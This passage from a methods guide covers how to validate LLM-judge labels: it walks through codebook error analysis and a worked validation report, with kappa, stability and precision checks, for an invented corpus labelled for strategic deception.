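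Reading the errors can also reveal a faulty codebook. Tai and Li review five to ten documents for each common error and decide whether the cause is the model, the codebook, the reference label or a question that the codebook never settled. In a codebook on political violence in Pakistan, the "assassination" rule covered any body found with bullet wounds, even if nobody knew whether the victim had been a target. Tightening that rule and the one for "other" raised the F1 score for "other" from 0.43 to 0.54 on unseen documents. However, a change to the credit-claiming codebook that helped Gemma on one category made Llama worse on it, so a team should test each revision on the judge it will use.

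### A worked validation report

The team with 100,000 documents wants to use its labels to publish the share of documents that show strategic deception and to select deceptive documents for a training experiment. It set these requirements before the final test, and the judge did not refuse any documents.

| Check | Requirement | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa between the two coders | At least 0.70 | 0.78 | Pass |
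| Labels that changed over three runs | At most 2% | 1% | Pass |
| Corrected share of deceptive documents | Within 0.5 points | 2.6% (2.4% to 3.0%) | Pass |
| Flagged documents that show deception | At least 90% | 60% (56% to 64%) | Fail |

The team can publish the corrected 2.6%, but not the 4.0% that the judge flagged. Kappa between the judge and the coders, weighted to match the corpus, is 0.72. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a survey of software engineering research, reported the same kappa on 350 random cases and took it as support for analysing the overall distribution of labels. In the invented corpus, the uncorrected total is more than 50% too high even with a kappa of 0.72.

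The labels aren't good enough for the training experiment, because about 1,600 of the 4,000 flagged documents don't show deception. Coders could read about 1,670 of the flagged documents to collect 1,000 real examples. The team could instead write a stricter prompt, but would have to test it on new documents.
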